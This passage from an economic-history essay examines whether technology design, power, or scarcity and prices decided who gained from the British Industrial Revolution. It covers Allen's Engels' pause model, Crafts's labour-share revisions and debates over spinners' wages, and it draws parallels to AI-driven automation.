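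In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Winner (1980) gave the most widely cited argument that power can be part of a design. He used "politics" to mean the arrangements of power and authority among people. He argued that a design can settle a dispute in a community, sometimes before anyone uses the technology for its official purpose. He also thought that some technologies might require a certain kind of authority however people designed them, so the only real choice would be whether to have them at all. Nuclear power was a common example.

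His industrial example is Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s the company spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines while its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, was fighting the iron moulders' union. He saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organized the union. Unskilled workers ran the new machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost than the old method. The company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

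If this is accurate, it is an extreme version of the craftsman example, because the employer's production costs went up. The old method worked and was cheaper, so efficiency cannot explain the result. But Winner relies on a single historian, Robert Ozanne. Winner also calls the machines largely untested, so McCormick may also have hoped to save money. Since the company gave the machines up, any lasting harm to the moulders came from losing their union. The company used the machines to fight an institution, the union, and a law protecting it might have been a sufficient defence.

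Critics have paid much more attention to Winner's other famous example, the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, the New York official Robert Moses had some 200 of them built too low for buses, to keep poor and Black people away from his park at Jones Beach. The story came from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that it rested on two interviews, at least one held about half a century after the events. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries anyway, and people could reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges concluded that Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to.

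Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the planning historian Thomas Campanella later measured 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* adds that Campanella traced the general idea of low bridges to earlier parkways in Westchester County, which banned commercial traffic for aesthetic reasons. The measurements make Caro's story more believable but don't prove what Moses intended. The height of the bridges made little practical difference while the ban on buses was in force, but it would matter if a later government lifted the ban, because changing a rule is much easier than raising 200 bridges.

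Winner's example of the tomato harvester, which involved no plot, is probably closer to how most technology develops. Researchers at the University of California designed a machine that picks a whole row at once, and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blames the long-standing tendency of public agricultural research to favour big agribusiness.

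The harvester shows how power over research budgets can affect workers even when no one intends to harm them. But a grower who kept picking by hand would have had to compete with cheaper tomatoes, and Winner describes no smaller machine that could have matched the cost. David Noble's study of rival machine tools, which Winner also mentions, is a better test because more than one design was available.

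Winner also describes how political pressure did change some designs. In the 1970s disabled Americans organized against buses, buildings and pavements they could not use, and designers began to rebuild them. Long neglect had caused most of the problem, and although the changes cost money, few people had an interest in keeping disabled people out. Large tomato growers, by contrast, had a lot to lose if the university stopped working on their machines.

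## The view that scarcity, prices and time decide

Many economic historians explain wages by scarcity, prices and time. Writers who stress design or power assume that an inventor, a mill owner or Parliament could have acted differently, but these historians doubt that any of them had much choice.

### A shortage of capital

Food prices are the simplest explanation of this kind. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made bread expensive in the early nineteenth century, the Corn Laws kept it expensive until 1846, and American grain made it cheap after 1870. If food prices were the main cause, real wages would have stagnated and then recovered regardless of which machines the mills had installed.

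The economist W. Arthur Lewis offered another explanation in 1954. He argued that poor countries have surplus farm labour, so factories can hire as many people as they want at subsistence pay, and wages rise only when the surplus runs out. But only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with at least 75 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were already high by international standards.

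Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, rejects Lewis's explanation, treats food prices as secondary and blames a shortage of capital. In his model, output depends on labour, capital and land:

Y = f(AL, K, T)

Y, K and L are output, capital and labour, as before, and T is land. A now measures inventions that let one worker do what previously took more than one, and AL is the amount of "effective" labour. If A doubles, each worker does the work that two did before.

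Each year the capital stock loses 2.4 per cent to wear and gains whatever people invest. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers, on average, saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all investment came from property owners. He estimates that capitalists saved about 20 per cent of profits and landowners about 14 per cent of rents:

I = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents

The result depends heavily on how easily employers could substitute capital for labour. Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810, which means they could hardly do it. Much of the investment went into housing and streets for growing towns, and every new worker needed a share of those. Most trades also had only one known set of tools. In the 1760s, weavers in England and India used similar looms despite very different wages.

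A simple example without land shows why this matters. Suppose output is £100, of which workers get £70 and owners of capital get £30. An invention lets each worker do the work of 1.1 workers, but the amount of equipment stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.2, output rises to about £106 and wages fall to about £65. The return on equipment rises by more than a third because equipment is now scarcer relative to effective labour. With an elasticity of 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, the same invention would raise wages by almost 7 per cent.

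Now suppose investors add a tenth to the stock of equipment. Output rises to £110 and wages rise to £77, so workers' pay has gone up by the full 10 per cent.

Allen thinks this happened to Britain over about half a century. By his estimate, A grew by 0.4 per cent a year before 1801 and by 1.3 per cent a year over the next three decades. The return on capital rose from around 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists kept saving the same fraction of their profits, but profits were larger, so investment rose from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. Eventually equipment grew as fast as effective labour, and wages began to keep up with output.

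### Technology or population

Allen used the model to simulate the period without some of its features. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he kept the inventions but removed population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because savers no longer had to finance housing and equipment for so many additional workers.

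But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly. Allen concludes that the pause required both rapid invention and a growing population, and that it ended when capital caught up. The model also produces the later rise in wages without cheap American grain, so he thinks food prices were not decisive.

Allen chose the model's settings to match the historical record for total output and for the division of income in 1770 and 1860. He gave it no information about how income was divided between those years, but it still put the turning point for wages at about the right date. That is a real success for the model if the wage series he used is right, which some historians dispute.

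But Allen inferred the low elasticity from the same fall in labour's share that he wanted to explain. If machines had been taking over workers' tasks, labour's share would also have fallen, and his method would have attributed the fall to a shortage of capital. He acknowledges that A covers both inventions that make workers more productive and the labour-displacing kind that Marx described. His simulations therefore show that the pause depended on invention, but they can't show whether a different kind of invention would also have caused one.

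Allen also writes that wages rising in line with productivity were "not a viable option", because income had to shift to property owners before they would save enough. This seems too strong. By his own estimate, capitalists saved only about £20 of every extra £100 in profit, so a government could in principle have taxed some of the rest and invested it. The British government instead borrowed heavily to fight Napoleon, and so competed with industry for savings. Higher wages may not have been viable given who saved and who governed, but that was partly a result of Britain's institutions.

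### Expensive workers and cheap coal

Scarcity may also determine which machines people invent. Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain industrialized first because its labour was unusually expensive and its coal unusually cheap. Foreign trade had expanded London from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700, and by the eighteenth century its labourers could earn about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence. A machine that used coal and capital to save labour could pay for itself in Britain but lose money almost anywhere else, so it made sense to invent it there.

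In a summary for VoxEU, Allen gives the spinning jenny as an example. An English exile, John Holker, smuggled one into France in 1771, and the French government promoted it. By the late 1780s England had more than 20,000 jennies and France had 900. The government also backed an English-style ironworks in Burgundy, with good raw materials and experienced English engineers, but coal cost too much and the venture failed.

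Allen's comparison of pottery kilns bears even more directly on design. English kilns were cheap to build but let most of their heat escape through a hole in the top. Chinese kilns passed the hot air through a series of chambers, which saved fuel but cost more to build and took more labour to run. Both designs worked, but a potter who built the wrong one for local fuel prices would have lost money, so hardly any potters in either country could afford to choose the alternative.

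Gains in efficiency eventually made British machines profitable even where coal was expensive or labour was cheap. Early steam engines burned 45 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour of work, and by the mid-nineteenth century engineers had cut this to 2 pounds. Manufacturers in other countries then adopted designs that British prices had once favoured, an example of the path dependence described earlier.

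### How much hand spinners earned

If expensive labour led people to invent spinning machines, hand spinning should have been expensive. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, tested this with about 2,500 records of spinners' pay from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Nearly all the spinners were women and children. Allen had assumed that a good full-time spinner produced a pound of yarn a day and earned 8 pence. Humphries and Schneider found that most earned 3 or 4 pence, and that their pay rose by only about 0.3 per cent a year. Adjusted for the cost of living, pay per pound of yarn fell.

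In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) replied that these women worked part-time. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of a full year, which at 8d a day comes to an average of 3.2d a day over the year, about the same as the earnings in the records. He objected that many of the records came from workhouses and spinning schools, whose spinners were likely to be slow. He also pointed out that the jenny saved women's labour, so people had less reason to buy one if women earned less.

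Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the Thread* that part-time work hardly matters, because merchants paid by the pound. A merchant who paid 8d for a pound of yarn paid the same whether the spinner took one day or two. They added more than 1,500 observations and still found no rise in pay or piece rates that could explain the inventions of the 1760s. Allen had earlier put spinners' pay at 12d a day around the time of those inventions, but he left that figure out of his reply.

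Part of the disagreement is about who bought the machine. Allen's calculations mostly concern a spinner who buys a jenny for herself and so saves her own time. For a merchant who employed hundreds of spinners, the cost per pound of yarn is the better measure. Humphries and Schneider seem to have the stronger case on timing, because a cost that was falling in real terms does not explain a sudden burst of invention well. Their evidence is less damaging to Allen's comparison with France, since they did not collect French spinners' pay. It also does not affect the cases of the kilns and steam engines.

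Humphries and Schneider give a reason for low pay that has little to do with scarcity. In Suffolk, merchants met once a year to agree on piece rates, and many of the women they employed had no other paid work nearby. If this was common, the wages that supposedly guided inventors already reflected employers' power.

### The time it takes to learn

A new machine may do little for output or pay until people have learned to use it. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) examines this in American cotton weaving. In 1902 a weaver produced more than 25 times as much cloth per hour as a weaver in 1802, and minded seven or eight power looms instead of one handloom. Bessen used patents, weaving manuals, mill records and measurements on working looms in museums to work out how much of this increase came from each major invention. He found that the inventions favoured labour-saving only modestly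 when mills first installed them, and that much of the labour-saving came later, as weavers became more skilled.

Power looms stopped often because threads broke and bobbins ran out, and someone had to restart them. A loom that could make four yards an hour made three if it ran 75 per cent of the time. A new weaver might keep it running only 20 per cent of the time and make less than one yard an hour.

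Suppose each loom runs for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention. One weaver can look after six looms in turn. If practice cuts that minute to 30 seconds, the same weaver can look after eleven, and output per weaver doubles without any change to the machines. Assigning more looms kept the weaver busy but left some looms waiting, so it was profitable where wages were high and looms were cheap. Bessen also finds that mills invested more in training when wages and prices made it worthwhile.

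This makes it hard to judge a machine by its design alone, because the labour a loom saved depended on decisions that mills made long after they bought it. In his later book *Learning by Doing* (2015), Bessen argued that weavers' pay also took decades to respond. It hardly rose in the early years of the power loom and increased substantially only later in the century, when weavers could take their skills to another mill that used similar methods. Immigration in the 1840s and 1850s probably added to the delay caused by slow learning, because it gave the mills many more people to hire.

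The Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz apply a related idea to the whole American workforce in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). They argue that new technology kept raising the demand for educated workers through the twentieth century, while schools and colleges raised the supply. The college premium, meaning how much more graduates earn than people who stopped at high school, depends on which grows faster:

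growth of the premium = (growth of demand − growth of supply) ÷ σ

Demand and supply here are for graduates relative to other workers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, which Goldin and Katz put at about 1.6. The relative supply of graduates grew by almost 4 per cent a year from 1960 to 1980, but by only about 2 per cent from 1980 to 2005. If relative demand grew steadily by 3.5 per cent a year, the premium would have fallen slightly in the first period and risen by about 0.9 per cent a year in the second, which is close to what happened.

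On this account, the gap widened mainly because the growth of education slowed, and inventors need not have changed direction. But Goldin and Katz infer demand from pay and supply, so "technology" in their formula could include anything else that made employers prefer graduates, such as trade or weaker unions. The formula also compares only two groups of workers, so it cannot show whether workers as a whole lost ground to owners of capital.

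### Technological determinism

Allen, Bessen, and Goldin and Katz all leave some room for choice, if only over saving and schooling, but *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) leaves almost none. Its authors run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. They argue that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged", meaning that each invention depends on earlier ones and appears soon after it becomes possible. In their view, people can speed up or delay inventions but will still get roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.

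Their first kind of evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier statement of the idea, lists many more cases, including photography, logarithms and the typewriter.

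Their second kind of evidence is that isolated civilizations develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cotton cloth, currency, street grids and professional armies.

This is good evidence that no single inventor matters very much, but poor evidence about how a machine divides work between people and equipment. Hall and Héroult found the same chemistry, but someone still had to decide how many people a smelter would employ, what they would do and how much training they would need. The comparison with the Aztecs is even coarser. If two societies have the same technology because both wove cotton, then a cottage loom and a steam-powered mill are the same technology too.

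British cotton spinning fits the pattern of simultaneous invention, yet it produced two different kinds of machine within a few years, the jenny for cottages and the water-frame for mills. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out any workable machine that nobody developed.

Barnett and colleagues give a separate argument that AI will replace workers instead of assisting them. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms without cleaners. This argument is about cost, and it is stronger than the argument from history. But the robots will replace the cleaner only if they are cheaper. Barnett and colleagues mention that people smuggled machine designs out of Britain despite an export ban, and treat this as evidence that bans fail. But having a design was not enough. The spinning jenny reached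 France in 1771 and did not spread, because French labour was too cheap. Cleaners might likewise keep their jobs for a long time by accepting less pay, which would slow automation without helping cleaners much.

Barnett and colleagues also weaken their case when they answer the objection that governments did restrict nuclear power. They reply that this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectricity were good substitutes, and they think people cannot give up a technology that does something nothing else can. But two machines that do the same job at about the same cost are also good substitutes for each other, so by their own test people could choose the one that was better for workers.

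Critics have mostly attacked the claim that nobody can steer technology. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Neither critic shows that steering would work in a competitive market, though the determinists have not shown that it must fail.

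Even if full automation were certain, the question of who gains would remain open. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (*Life after work*, 2025) expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but most people to become much better off anyway, partly because they also have income from investments. That depends on who owns the investments, which no tech tree determines. The pace of automation would matter too. In Allen's model, wages stagnated because invention outpaced saving, so spreading the same inventions over a longer period would have made the stagnation milder but slowed growth.

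## Did British wages stall? Measuring Engels' pause

Allen designed his model to explain why British wages fell so far behind output, but economic historians disagree about the size of the gap. They differ on prices, whose earnings to count, and how many days a year people worked.

Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose only 12 per cent. He finds no growth in the real wage from 1800 to 1830. Over the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose 90 per cent and the real wage rose 123 per cent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its old level by 1900. The share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to more than 40, and the rate of profit roughly doubled.

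The two best-known figures, 46 per cent growth in output per worker and 12 per cent growth in real wages, need correcting. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020, published in a journal in 2022) recalculated the growth of output per worker by Allen's own method and got 39 per cent. The 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index. Allen's model used the same earnings with a revised cost-of-living index, which gives 18 per cent. The corrected gap, 39 against 18 per cent, is still large but much smaller than the one people usually quote.

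### Two ways to measure a real wage

Crafts's more basic objection is that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share. For example, suppose a spinner makes 20 pounds of yarn a week, which sells for 10 pence a pound, and earns 100 pence. Ignoring the cost of the raw cotton, labour gets half of the 200 pence. A better machine then doubles output to 40 pounds, competition halves the price to 5 pence, and the wage stays at 100 pence. Labour still gets half, but if bread costs what it did before, the spinner can't buy any more of it. Output per worker has doubled, but the gain has gone to the people who buy yarn rather than to the spinner or the employer.

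What Crafts calls real consumption earnings are wages divided by the cost of living, and they measure what workers could buy. The real product wage is the wage divided by the price of what the economy produces, and it measures what labour cost employers in terms of their own output. Only the product wage can be compared with output per worker to find labour's share of income.

In Britain the two measures moved apart because cotton cloth and other manufactures fell in price much faster than the things workers spent most of their money on. Britain exported much of the cloth. Between 1801 and 1840, the amount of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by almost half, so foreign customers, like the buyers of yarn in the example, received part of the gain.

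Allen could not have made this calculation in 2009, because Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues did not publish the annual price index it requires until 2015. Crafts combined their output and price figures with the money wages Allen had used. The table gives Crafts's results and, for comparison, Allen's labour shares. The first three columns are indexed to 100 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Real consumption earnings | Real product wage | Labour share, Crafts (%) | Labour share, Allen (%) |
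|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

Crafts took 55.8 per cent as the labour share in 1800 and worked out the other years from it:

labour share = 55.8 × (product wage ÷ product wage in 1800) ÷ (output per worker ÷ output per worker in 1800)

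For 1840 this is 55.8 × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8), or 59.2 per cent. Putting consumption earnings into the formula instead gives 51.3 per cent, which is close to Allen's 49.0. So for 1840 the choice of prices accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points between them. (For 1860 the formula gives about 62 per cent instead of the 60.2 that Crafts prints. The share is higher than in 1800 either way.)

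Allen had partly anticipated this objection. Labour's share can be calculated without a price index, by dividing a year's total wages by its total income, both in that year's prices. Allen did this with older national accounts and still found a fall, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The dispute is therefore also about how large national income was, and Crafts has the newer data on that. Allen's own later work also supports Crafts. In 2019 Allen estimated incomes from tables of social classes drawn up at the time, and found that labour's share was 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts seems to be right about the labour share after 1800.

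Crafts's figures still show a pause in living standards. Consumption earnings grew by less than 5 per cent between 1800 and 1830, so a worker who stayed in the same sort of job would hardly have noticed an improvement. Labour's share also fell, but earlier, from 61 per cent in 1770 to about 56 per cent in 1800. He thinks the term "Engels' pause", if it describes the labour share at all, fits the late eighteenth century better.

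Profits grew from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860. But over the same period land rents shrank from 22 per cent to less than 9, and Crafts concludes that the new rich gained at the expense of the old rich.

Crafts finds it more surprising that there was so little growth to share. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830. Steam contributed about 0.02 percentage points a year to this growth between 1800 and 1830, and only 0.2 points a year over the next twenty years. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4 per cent of workers.

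### Whose earnings, and for how many days

Crafts deliberately kept the pessimistic wage data to test whether Allen's findings held with better output figures. Other historians reject the wage data. Feinstein estimated the average earnings of manual workers. Allen raised these estimates by 14 per cent to cover salaried staff and the self-employed, assuming that their earnings lead over manual workers never changed.

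In Clark's series, which draws heavily on the day wages of men in farming and building, real wages rise 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. That would completely close the gap with output, even using Allen's original output figure. Allen replies that the difference comes mainly from Clark's price index, and that an index combining the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's is much closer to Feinstein's. He also points out that wages pause even in Clark's series, though less sharply, and that his model works almost as well when he fits it to Clark's wages.

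Another weakness of day wages is that nobody knows how many days people worked. Historians have usually assumed 250 a year in every century. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) avoided the assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year. Many of these men also got board and lodging, so the researchers added the price of a standard basket of food, fuel, clothing and rent. On this measure, real income rose 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

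They then asked how many days a year a day labourer would have had to work to earn as much as a man with a yearly contract. For the Industrial Revolution, the answer is well over 300. At 20 pence a day, a labourer earns 5,000 pence in 250 days and 6,000 in 300. Working the longer year gives him a fifth more to spend, but he gives up 50 days of rest, and each day's work buys no more than before.

A longer working year also makes the gap between output and wages look too wide. Output per worker includes what people produced on the extra days, but a day wage multiplied by a fixed 250 days leaves out what they earned on them. Allen acknowledges that he did not adjust for this, and that some of the productivity growth he reports may be due to harder work.

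Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labour's share was at its lowest, under 60 per cent, early in industrialization and rose to about 65 per cent by the end. They call this a "more nuanced" version of Engels' pause. They compared output with wages adjusted for the cost of living, so Crafts's objection applies to them too. Their method also assumes that day labourers could find as much work as they wanted. If they couldn't, 300 days is too many and the typical labourer was poorer than the series implies. Yearly contracts were becoming unusual by then, and in 1871 only about 16 per cent of hired farm workers had one.

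These day-wage and yearly series for unskilled workers all cover only men. In *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2015) collected some 6,000 payments to unskilled women and found that their pay depended on the kind of contract they could take. Between the 1770s and the 1840s, pay for women who worked by the day, many of them married, rose from 6.2 to 6.7 pence a day. Pay for women on yearly contracts, who were mostly young and single, rose from the equivalent of 9.2 pence a day to 17.9. Male farm labourers' pay rose from 12.4 pence a day to 20.8.

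The standard basket became about 32 per cent more expensive over the same years. In real terms, men gained 27 per cent, women on yearly contracts gained 48 per cent and women on day rates lost 18 per cent. The samples for the 1840s are small, with around 50 payments for each group of women. If the comparison stops at the 1830s, men gained 26 per cent, women on yearly contracts 16 per cent and women on day rates 5 per cent. Either way, women who could not work full-time away from home fell a long way behind men, and an average of men's wages does not show this.

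Humphries and Weisdorf link the loss to the machines because the gap between men's pay and women's day rates began to widen in the 1760s, about when spinning machinery began to compete with hand spinners. They also point to a long decline in farm work for women. As a result, families depended more on the husband's wage. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that an unskilled man could not support a wife and three children at a respectable standard on his pay alone until the nineteenth century.

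### War, bread and population

Crafts's figures also allow a rough check on the food-price explanation. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and consumption earnings barely moved, from 109.3 in 1790 to 109.6 in 1810. War and bad harvests made bread expensive, which is a good explanation for the lack of growth.

They explain the 1820s less well. After five years of peace, consumption earnings rose by only 2.4 per cent over the decade, while output per worker rose by almost 8 per cent. The Corn Laws were in force throughout and may be part of the reason. But manufactures were also becoming cheaper, which widens the gap between the two kinds of real wage just as expensive food does. These figures can't separate the two effects.

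Consumption earnings rose 17 per cent between 1840 and 1850. The timing fits Parliament's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, but most of the gain seems to have come from wages rising relative to prices in general. The product wage rose 18 per cent in the same decade. Food mattered more in workers' budgets than in national output, so if cheaper food had caused most of the gain, consumption earnings should have risen faster than the product wage.

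ITIF also blames the harvests, along with Britain's debt from the Napoleonic Wars, for holding down both output and incomes. But a cause that lowers output and wages equally cannot explain why wages fell behind output. Expensive bread can explain the gap, because it hurt workers more than it hurt the economy as a whole.

Population growth is the most important of the causes unrelated to machines. Population grew by about 0.36 per cent a year from 1700 to 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year over the next half-century. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could support growth of a little under 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had roughly 35 per cent more people than growth at that rate would have produced. In earlier centuries each extra 1 per cent of population had lowered wages by about 0.7 per cent. The extra 35 per cent should therefore have cut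 wages by about a quarter, but wages rose 11.6 per cent.

By this calculation, workers in 1820 earned nearly 50% more than they would have without the new methods. This may be an overestimate, because it assumes a relationship from the old economy still held as the economy changed. But it shows that wages could have stagnated even if machines helped most workers. Judging the machines' effect requires knowing how wages would have moved without them, which no wage series can show directly.

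### A comparison with Prussia

One way around the problem is to compare places within a single country, where people faced the same wars and much the same laws. *Industrialization and the Return to Labor* (Becker and Hornung, 2025) does this for Prussia, the largest German state, using the day wages of unskilled men in 667 state forests at ten-year intervals from 1800 to 1879. Forest labourers did similar work everywhere and could leave for a mine or factory, so their pay should reflect the local demand for unskilled labour. Industry grew up near coal, and wages had no effect on where the coal was.

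In Prussia, wages near coalfields were no different from wages elsewhere until the middle of the century. Industry began to grow rapidly in the 1850s, and by 1879 wages within 30 kilometres of a coalfield had risen about 11 per cent more than wages further away. The gap was still widening in 1914. More than 3,000 household accounts from 1859 onwards show that low-skilled workers gained more from living near coal than skilled workers and mechanics did.

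The researchers then tested what might link coal to wages. The number of steam engines and the demand for low-skilled workers explained most of the connection, while larger firms and the move from farming into manufacturing added little. They interpret this to mean that steam raised productivity enough to outweigh the jobs it displaced. These results are less certain than the wage gap itself, because employers may also have bought engines where wages were already rising.

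Prussia's history fits poorly with the view that wages could not rise until workers gained power. The state banned most workers' associations until 1869, and collective wage agreements were rare until about 1900, yet unskilled pay near the coalfields was rising from the 1850s. Broader institutions did matter, because Prussia had abolished serfdom and weakened the guilds early in the century, which left workers free to move to better-paid jobs.

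The study also found no sign of an early phase in which industry held wages down. German wages stagnated before about 1850, much as British wages had, but coal-powered industry had not yet spread very far in Germany. Prussia may have missed the worst phase because it adopted steam power after British engineers had spent decades improving it. Comparing regions also shows only how they fared relative to each other, so wages near coal could have risen faster than wages elsewhere while profits rose faster still.

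### What each view needs from the numbers

The view that the direction of technology determines who gains requires a fall in labour's share of income, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model automation holds wages down by reducing that share. If Crafts is right, labour's share did not fall after 1800, when the power loom and the factory spread. Crafts suggests that new work may have made up for the work machines took over, and notes that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. The fall in labour's share before 1800 gives little support to the view that technology's direction was decisive, because cheap yarn was making hand-loom weavers prosperous in those years.

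A steady labour share is less of a problem for writers who stress power. Workers may have kept their share only by working more days in worse conditions, which a series of annual wages would not show. But these writers still have to explain why workers with so little power kept their share while landlords, who dominated Parliament, lost more than half of theirs.

The results are mixed for the view that scarcity, prices and time determine who gains from industrialization. The gap between consumption and product wages, the pressure of population and the slow arrival of steam all support it. Allen's version, in which capital was scarce, fits the evidence less well, because it explains a large fall in labour's share after 1800 that probably did not happen. It could still explain the smaller fall before 1800.

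People arguing about AI mostly cite the episode without these distinctions. Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019) used Allen's figures of 46 and 12 per cent as a warning about automation, and the figures have circulated widely since. Even James Pethokoukis, whom ITIF calls a techno-optimist, wrote in the Washington Post in August 2025 that AI might bring another such pause, and worried that politicians would slow the technology instead of waiting for the benefits.

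ITIF is right that labour's share changed little, but its reply omits that living standards lagged behind output in the newer data too. ITIF also cites a study that found large material gains after 1820, some sixty years after the Industrial Revolution began. And if British productivity grew too slowly to make the period a good model for AI, as Crafts argues, optimists can't take much comfort from the period either.

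In *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' pause recur?"), Li Jia and Zhang Dandan (2026) accept Allen's account of Britain but doubt that AI will follow the whole pattern. In Allen's model, more machines eventually made workers more valuable because each needed the other. AI can also replace workers, so they think the length of any new pause depends largely on how people use AI. They add that modern capital markets can raise money much faster than Victorian savers could, though shortages of computing power and electricity might still send most of the early gains to the owners of capital.

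### What a national average hides

Even a perfect series for national wages could not show whether machines ruined particular trades. If one worker in twenty-five loses two-thirds of his pay and the other twenty-four each gain 3 per cent, the average rises slightly. Hand-loom weavers made up about that share of workers in 1820, and their losses were about that severe.

The national labour share is just as poor a guide to changes within industries. Even if labour's share had fallen from 60 to 40 per cent in every textile, metal and machine-making firm in Britain, the national share would have dropped by less than three points, assuming those industries' part of national income matched their 13.4 per cent of employment. Estimates of the national share for 1840 differ by far more than that drop.

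Crafts rejects the idea of a long national decline in labour's share, but he still calls the effect of mechanization on some workers "devastating". His examples include the weavers and the farm labourers who lost their winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted between 1830 and 1832.

The average wage can also rise even if no worker's pay does, when young people enter better-paid trades as older workers leave poorly paid ones. A man who had been a handloom weaver since 1800 would have been about seventy by the time wages were clearly rising, and the jobs that raised the average were mostly open to people who had never woven by hand.

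## Cotton machines and the workers who met them

Machines changed work in cotton earlier and more completely than in any other British industry, but some cotton workers did far better than others. Women who spun by hand lost a trade that had employed hundreds of thousands of them. Handloom weavers gained from cheap yarn at first but later fell into poverty. The men who ran the largest spinning machines earned good wages for most of the nineteenth century, even after employers asked an engineer for a machine that could replace them. Design determined these outcomes only if someone could have built a workable alternative, at a competitive cost, that would have left the workers better off.

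### Three spinning machines

A woman spinning cotton by hand used her fingers to draw out a roving, a loose rope of fibres, while a wheel twisted it into yarn. The wheel had a single spindle, so she made one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, a weaver near Blackburn, built the first spinning jenny, which had eight spindles. A wooden clasp replaced the spinner's fingers and held a row of rovings. The spinner drew the clasp back to stretch the fibres, turned a wheel to twist them, and then wound the yarn onto the spindles as the clasp returned.

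He had built the jenny for a household like his own. Cloth manufacturers around Blackburn had begun to give each weaver raw cotton along with finished linen thread, and to pay one price for the woven piece. The weaver had to find someone to spin the cotton, but local women could earn good wages spinning wool for Yorkshire firms. With a jenny, his children could do work that had previously needed skilled fingers. Families could also afford one. Lancashire parish officers bought two for paupers in the 1770s, at 34 and 36 shillings.

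Richard Arkwright's water-frame of 1769 spun continuously. Pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the last, drew out the roving while spindles twisted and wound the yarn. The machine took little skill to operate, and Arkwright's licences confined it to large mills.

Samuel Crompton's mule, from about 1779, combined rollers with the stop-and-start motion of the jenny. Its spindles stood on a carriage that rolled outwards to stretch and twist the yarn, then back to wind it up. Early mules were hand-powered, and some spinners had them at home, but large ones were heavy to push. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024) examines the records of Samuel Oldknow, a maker of fine cotton, from 1788 to 1792. It found no direct pay discrimination. Men earned more than women there because they had the strength to work the larger mules, which more easily spun the finest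 and best-paid yarn. Spinning was therefore becoming men's work before the mule moved into factories.

### How much labour the machines saved

*After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual figures for the labour saved in cotton spinning are misleading. Those figures give a fall from more than 50,000 hours per 100 pounds of cotton to about 300, but they are for yarn so fine that nobody in Britain spun it before the mule, and the 50,000-hour figure comes from hand spinners in India.

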